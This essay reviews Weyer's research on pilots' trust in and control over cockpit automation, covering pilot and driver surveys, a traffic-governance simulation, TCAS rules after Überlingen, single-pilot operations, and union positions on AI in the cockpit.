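The pilots chose whether to take part, so those with strong opinions about automation may be overrepresented. Only about a tenth of the sample came from low-cost airlines and other competitors of Lufthansa. The results describe a group of mostly Lufthansa and Eurowings pilots better than they describe the profession as a whole.

In the abstract of his 2015 working paper, *Can pilots still fly?*, Weyer calls existing knowledge of pilots' attitudes partly out of date, but his own data were already seven years old. The pilots filled in the questionnaire almost a year before the loss of Air France 447, so their answers cannot reflect anything the profession learned from the accident. Despite the paper's title, Weyer asked pilots about their attitudes and did not test their flying.

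### Drivers and the simulator

In 2010 Weyer and colleagues tested the loss-of-control thesis in a survey of 118 car drivers, this time asking directly how much control they felt they had. The cars had six assistance systems on average. According to the thesis, drivers with more systems should have felt less in control, but for systems that share the driving, such as adaptive cruise control, they felt more in control. Weyer concludes that the survey does not confirm the thesis.

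The finding counts against the idea that every added device makes people feel less in control. It supports little beyond that, because people who like technology may both buy more of it and feel more at ease with it. Most of these drivers also had little experience with anything like an automated cockpit, since only 18% of the cars had adaptive cruise control and about 10% had lane keeping.

Weyer also argues that a driver's general attitude to technology matters much more than bad experiences with it, but the correlations do not support this. Attitude correlated with felt control at .326 and malfunctions at −.314, which is almost as strong in the opposite direction. He discounts the second figure because it comes mainly from a small group of drivers who had experienced malfunctions and felt very little control, but those are the drivers his thesis is about.

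The SimHybS experiments give a reason to be wary of high confidence, because many participants stopped pursuing goals that were still their responsibility. Weyer could detect this misunderstanding by comparing what participants believed with how the software had divided the work, which isn't possible with a questionnaire alone. A pilot with the same misunderstanding might report high confidence and high symmetry, and would look like a success in the 2008 survey.

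### Other surveys of pilots

Weyer wrote in 2017 that researchers had surveyed pilots only four times since a well-known American survey in 1989, and that only one of the four surveys had dealt with trust. He overlooked at least two other surveys, whose questions about trust were more direct than his.

Kappenberger and Stepniczka, in *HMIAC*, report on a 2010 survey by the German Aerospace Center, which also recruited through Vereinigung Cockpit. Of the 74 pilots analysed, more than 90% trusted the cockpit systems, and Airbus and Boeing pilots hardly differed, as in Weyer's survey. In unexpected or critical situations, however, nearly 90% mostly trusted their own assessment, and only about 70% relied on the information from the systems. A similar share trusted their colleague's judgement. This is some of the better evidence that pilots put people and machines on the same level, although they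 trusted both less than their own assessment.

Knecht, Mühlethaler and colleagues surveyed 223 airline pilots, most of whom flew Airbus aircraft, for *Vertrauen in die Automatisierung, fehlende Situation Awareness & Fertigkeitsverlust durch automatisierte Systeme* (2014). About 78% felt at least somewhat safer in a highly automated aircraft than in a traditional one. Yet 75% worried about losing their manual flying skills, and 66% said they did not clearly understand some features of the automation. Pilots who had more often seen the automation do something inexplicable felt less safe with it, though the relationship was weak.

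These answers make it hard to simply accept or reject the loss-of-control thesis. Most pilots felt safer with automation, though most also did not fully understand it, so Weyer's finding that perceived complexity does not reduce confidence may well be right, despite the weakness of his measure. The finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because pilots can be comfortable with a system without being able to work out what it is doing.

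Instructors in the survey by Knecht and colleagues were more worried than other pilots, significantly so about the ability to scan and monitor the instruments. Bender, Hayden and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, found a similar gap in interviews with seven American trainees and four instructors. The trainees felt ready to fly by hand when necessary, while the instructors saw overreliance and complacency. Eleven people are too few to prove much, but instructors watch other pilots make mistakes, so their view is a useful check on what pilots report about themselves.

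Recent surveys also cover artificial intelligence. For *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (2025), Miller, Holley and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots, including some flight instructors, between November 2024 and August 2025. About 52% trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, but only 17% would trust its decision as much as a human's. Being able to override the AI and stay informed about what it was doing was important to 93%. The paper's text overstates the pilots' enthusiasm. It reports that 73% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but only 35% agreed, and the reported figure includes the 39% who chose the neutral answer.

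Pilots' demand for ultimate authority thus looks as strong as in 2008. Perceived symmetry is harder to compare because Weyer asked about the automation pilots already flew with, while "AI" in the newer questionnaire could mean anything from a ground-proximity warning, the example given there, to a system that does not exist yet.

In *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) used an established scale to measure trust in automation among 125 active, former and prospective pilots. Those who trusted automation more were more willing to accept smaller crews (a correlation of .32), though four in five respondents rejected the idea. In their written answers, many described automation as valuable support but not as a replacement for the second pilot. Pilots can evidently trust automation a good deal without regarding it as a colleague, a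 difference that Weyer's six statements could not measure.

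## Lessons for the design and governance of autonomous systems

Nearly all the pilots in Weyer's survey insisted on having final authority over the automation. Pilots can make little use of that authority if they cannot follow what the automation is doing or have never practised taking over, and Weyer's advice to designers and airlines starts from this problem.

### Designing with the operators

Designers can respond to human error by automating more. Weyer and Reineke call this an endless spiral, because each new device merely moves the border between human and machine. Someone still has to recognise what situation the aircraft is in, such as cruising or approaching to land, then choose the right control mode and switch to it. The pilot does this in a partly automated aircraft, but in a fully automated one it has been done in advance by software engineers, who may never have flown an aircraft.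 The engineers can also make mistakes, and they learn whether their solution suits a real situation only from incidents and accidents.

The alternative in the 2005 paper is to involve operators in planning and designing the system, and to improve communication between them and the machine. In 2017 Weyer added an argument from the work psychologist Gudela Grote, who distinguishes minimising uncertainty by planning ahead from coping with it as it arises. Software is a form of planning ahead. A program meant to cover every eventuality becomes too complex for operators to understand, but a simpler one may offer no solution to an unforeseen event and may even prevent operators from applying their own, as Weyer believes happened in the Warsaw accident. He therefore wants operators to have a say in how people and machines divide the work, and some freedom to act within that division.

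This underrates what moving a decision to an engineer can achieve. Engineers have months to work on a decision that a pilot must make in seconds, and they can test a rule against thousands of simulated encounters and correct it for a whole fleet at once. Their mistakes also reach the whole fleet, as the faulty reversal logic in TCAS did, so it matters a lot how well they can foresee the situation. Two aircraft on converging paths pose a fairly simple geometric problem, but a landing in shifting wind on a wet runway is much harder to anticipate, and Weyer's case for leaving the crew some discretion is stronger there.

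The early history of TCAS supports Weyer's call to listen to operators. When developers first flew the system in 1982, it was unreliable and pilots did not accept it, but the 1994 version won wide approval. The pilots' resistance pointed to a real fault, but Weyer gives no test for distinguishing such resistance from attachment to old habits.

### Practice and time for rare failures

Automation takes over the routine work pilots used to learn from, so Weyer wants training to replace that experience. He recommends intensive simulator sessions on unexpected situations. He also says pilots should have enough manual skill to switch the automation off and fly by hand for a few minutes while the crew works out the fault. Finally, he wants crews to develop a shared picture of the situation before and during every flight, so that each pilot knows what the other knows if they have to improvise.

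Training must also remove old habits, because people fall back on them under stress. In the 2005 paper, Weyer recalls that after changing cars he spent weeks tapping the part of the steering wheel where his old car had the button for switching off the cruise control. A pilot who has obeyed controllers for twenty years must unlearn a similar habit before TCAS can be of use.

Weyer takes as his model the "high-reliability organisation", such as air traffic control or an aircraft carrier's crew, which runs dangerous operations with very few disasters. Staff in these organisations follow the hierarchy in routine work, defer to expertise over rank when the workload peaks, and take up rehearsed roles in an emergency. Weyer points out that the theory does not explain how people know which mode they are in, or what happens in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

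That second criticism also applies to his own call for more scenarios, because instructors can only script failures that somebody has thought of. It applies less to his advice to "fly the aircraft first, then diagnose", because general habits like this one probably carry over to new situations better than drills for particular faults do.

Training cannot give crews more time to react. Over Überlingen, they had 50 seconds between the first TCAS alert and the collision, however well prepared they were. More time has to come from buffers, such as wider spacing between aircraft or earlier warnings. Weyer and Reineke, following the American sociologist Charles Perrow, observe that denser traffic and more demanding flights often use up the gains from safety devices. Buffers reduce capacity, and Weyer does not say how much of it airlines should give up.

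### Controllers, free flight and the double trap

*Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems* (Weyer, 2006) distinguishes two basic ways to manage traffic. Under central control, one authority directs all participants, while under decentralised self-coordination the participants or their machines settle conflicts directly with each other.

In air traffic, central control means that a controller directs every aircraft, because only the controller sees the whole airspace. In a fully networked version, a centre would also collect everyone's intentions and calculate the best use of the available space. Weyer, who calls this totalitarian control, wrote in 2008 that everyone would have to follow the plan, even when they would gain by breaking it, and that the centre would have to monitor and steer each vehicle in real time.

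The purest form of self-coordination in aviation is "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and use onboard technology to keep clear of other aircraft, while controllers would mostly monitor. This gives pilots more freedom and responsibility, but sensible individual choices can add up to a result nobody wants. For example, drivers who follow their navigation systems around a jam push traffic into residential streets, and self-steering vehicles in container terminals have formed unplanned clusters. Weyer considered it an open question whether self-coordination could be as safe as the existing system.

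Weyer takes a third mode, central control of decentralised systems, from the American researcher Gene Rochlin. In Rochlin's account, mainframe computers supported planning from the top, and personal computers then gave individual users more independence. Networks later allowed the centre to intervene in the work of units that still looked independent. Weyer's example is the inventory system of a large retail group. In air traffic, aircraft would still negotiate with each other, but a centre would receive all their data and could overrule any of them. The arrangement is meant to combine flexibility with overall control. Rochlin worries that it requires standardised procedures and uses up "slack", the spare room people need to react to surprises and to learn.

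Weyer and Reineke conclude that society faces a "double trap". If it relies on self-organising systems, they may escape control, and nobody may have the means to regain it. But a network of controls built to prevent this may become totalitarian and destroy the self-organisation that made the systems useful.

"Totalitarian" is a poor description of air traffic control. Controllers have tracked airliners by radar for decades, and crews have to obey them, without any obvious loss of political freedom. The 2005 paper itself explains that people comply willingly because everyone in aviation agrees that safety comes first. The warning fits road traffic better because the same technology would record private journeys there.

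Pilots do have a narrower worry about surveillance. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the European Cockpit Association (ECA) included it in a joint position paper, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). According to de Vos's *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (2026), the associations reject any use of safety data for performance surveillance or discipline without explicit collective consent. They are also wary of eye-tracking and other sensors that monitor the pilot's body.

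Weyer expected self-coordination to gradually replace central control in aviation, and in 2008 he speculated that road, rail and air traffic might converge on mixed forms of control by 2020. The change has been much smaller for airliners. European airlines can now plan more direct routes through large parts of the upper airspace, but controllers still keep the aircraft apart.

### Football traffic in a simulator

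Weyer's team used SUMO-S, a computer model of the roads around Dortmund's football stadium before a match, to compare three modes of governance. The simulated drivers' goal was to reach a suitable car park quickly, and the traffic centre's was to get everyone there before kick-off. The centre could close routes under "hard" control but only post recommendations on road signs under "soft" control. In the third mode, the drivers coordinated among themselves.

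The drivers also differed in temperament. Some dropped their plans when they received a recommendation, stubborn ones ignored it, and two other types fell in between. The team tested each mode with four mixtures of drivers and ran each of the twelve combinations 500 times. The table gives the results for stability, measured by how much the average speed fluctuated at points prone to jams, so lower figures are better.

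| Mode | Only compliant drivers | Realistic mix | More compliant mix | More stubborn mix | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard control | 5.86 | 8.01 | 9.34 | 9.31 | 8.89 |
| Soft control | 6.30 | 10.19 | 5.82 | 9.59 | 8.53 |
| Self-coordination | 8.50 | 10.06 | 10.18 | 10.60 | 10.28 |

The team had expected self-coordination to do best, since much of the literature praises it, but on average it did worst. Some form of control also did better on most of the other measures, such as travel time. Weyer stresses that the result depends on the drivers as well as the mode, and that soft control worked best with the more compliant mix of drivers.

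Soft control leads in the last column only because of that one figure, 5.82. In the realistic mix it did slightly worse than self-coordination, and hard control did clearly better than both. Oddly, hard control did worse with the more compliant mix than with the realistic one, and Weyer does not explain why. The stability measure also does not include speed, so slow, even traffic scores as well as traffic that flows. The experiment is decent evidence against a general preference for self-organisation, but only weak evidence that recommendations work better than orders.

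Little of this applies to aviation. Pilots have to follow instructions, so the first column is the closest match, and hard control did best there. But SUMO-S's driving model assumes that vehicles normally do not collide, so it cannot show which mode prevents collisions, the main question about free flight. Weyer acknowledges that the team did not test how the system handles incidents, and that incidents might change the results. Unlike aircraft in flight, cars can also wait in a queue with their engines off. The simulation may offer some insight into managing the flow of arrivals at a busy airport, but hardly any into keeping two airliners apart.

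### Society as a laboratory

No simulator can show everything a new technology will do once people use it. In the late 1980s, Weyer and Wolfgang Krohn used the phrase "society as a laboratory" to describe how developers test new technology partly in use, with the public bearing some of the risk. Weyer and Reineke estimate that the learning period for a radically new technology lasts around 15 years, and they expect the institutions that control it to take longer.

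Their reason is that the technology and its surroundings have to change together. Bruno Latour had shown that Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine worked only after farmers changed their practices. TCAS likewise needed new habits among pilots and controllers as well as reliable electronics. The 15-year figure is a rule of thumb from case studies in aviation, road traffic and military technology, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

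For regulators, the idea implies that testing continues after approval. They should introduce a technology in limited steps, collect reports of near misses and act on them before an accident happens. The near-collision off Japan was such a warning, seventeen months before Überlingen, but European rules did not require all airliners to have the corrected software, with improved reversal logic, until December 2015.

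The experiment metaphor is uncomfortable because passengers never agreed to take part in one. A manufacturer could also use the metaphor to excuse releasing a product too early. Weyer and Reineke ask for "carefully conducted" experiments but do not say what should make a regulator stop one.

They also warn that society can seldom withdraw a technology after its release. Regulators can at least withdraw permissions. The US Federal Aviation Administration had allowed a single pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*, reports that it ended these exemptions on 29 September 2026. The reasons included widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026). This was easier than abolishing a technology because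 the aircraft stay in service, but real-world experiments need this kind of correction.

### TCAS after Überlingen

ICAO has since changed the rules that Weyer criticised. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

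This fits Weyer's demand for a consistent organisation of the airspace, and it mostly takes the second-order decision away from the crew. It also combines the two modes of governance by using central control for normal traffic and self-coordination for the last seconds. The TCAS instruction marks when to switch between them, which Weyer found missing from the theory of high-reliability organisations.

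The rule still works only if the controller knows about the TCAS instruction. Weyer and Reineke wanted a data link to send it to the controller automatically, because radio reports are unreliable in an emergency. At Überlingen, the controller repeated his order to descend seven seconds after TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb. A working link might have prevented the repeated order, but not the first one.

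Autopilots that fly the TCAS manoeuvre go against the 2005 paper, which uses a direct link between TCAS and the autopilot as its example of forced automation. Airbus introduced such a mode on the A380 in 2009. The autopilot carries out the TCAS instruction unless the pilot disconnects it, which corresponds to level 6 on the scale Weyer borrowed. The objection to Weyer's design advice seems right in this case, because the mode removes the risk that a startled pilot reacts late or pulls too hard, and the manoeuvre is simple enough for engineers to define in advance.

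His point about the moving border still holds, however. A pilot already flying by hand to obey a controller, as the Tupolev's was, would still have to decide whether to reverse course. Pilots also need to know at once which system is flying. IFALPA's *Crew awareness of authority over systems affecting flight path energy* calls for clear indications of this and for the ability to override or disengage such systems instantly.

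### Fewer pilots in the cockpit

Plans for smaller crews are a harder test of Weyer's advice, because they would take a pilot out of the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot rests outside the cockpit during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, citing advances in technology, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and industry needs. According to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the research and concluded in 2025 that nobody could currently show even the cruise-only version to be as safe as normal operations. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the unsolved risks: a lone pilot may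 fall ill, grow tired or doze off, and has nobody to check their actions.

That headline overstates the findings. The researchers judged today's cockpits, and a disclaimer in EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* attributes the opinions to the contractor alone. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) more accurately describes the outcome as a pause, with further research and new cockpit technology needed before EASA can recommend going ahead.

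The pause is consistent with Weyer's advice, but the project's aim conflicts with it. His call for a shared picture of the situation assumes a second person. Air France 447 also got into trouble during the cruise, while the captain was resting. Having only one pilot in the cockpit would have prevented anyone from taking back the controls unannounced, but it would also have left no colleague to notice a mistake.

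Pilots strongly oppose smaller crews. In the survey by Kranich and colleagues, their acceptance averaged 1.85 on a five-point scale, with 2.12 for the cruise-only version and 1.59 for single-pilot flying. Pilots who felt less secure in their jobs were no more opposed than the others, which is some evidence against the suspicion that pilots are protecting their jobs. It does not rule this out, because the measure of job insecurity was only moderately reliable and a large majority rejected the idea anyway. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign by the International Transport Workers' Federation, does treat smaller crews as a threat to jobs across aviation.

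Those who could imagine the cruise-only version wanted clear procedures, support from the ground and highly reliable automation whose behaviour they could understand. These conditions are close to Weyer's design advice, but an airline could meet them all and still lose the second pilot's judgement.

### Options or orders

Similar demands now shape the debate about artificial intelligence in the cockpit. EASA (2026) calls its approach human-centred, which matches Weyer's intention. Yet the technical guidance it is preparing already extends to a third level, beyond assistance and human–AI cooperation.

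ECA and IFALPA want humans to keep command and make the final decisions. According to de Vos, they hold that pilots must be able to understand how an AI system arrives at its proposals and to override it at any time. They also want whoever is responsible for the outcome to have matching control. Weyer's position is similar, but his concept of the hybrid system does not settle this last point.

The associations also want AI systems to present options rather than directives. This would be a mistake as a general rule. TCAS is not an AI system in their sense, but it shows the problem. If it let both crews choose between climbing and descending, they might both climb or both descend.
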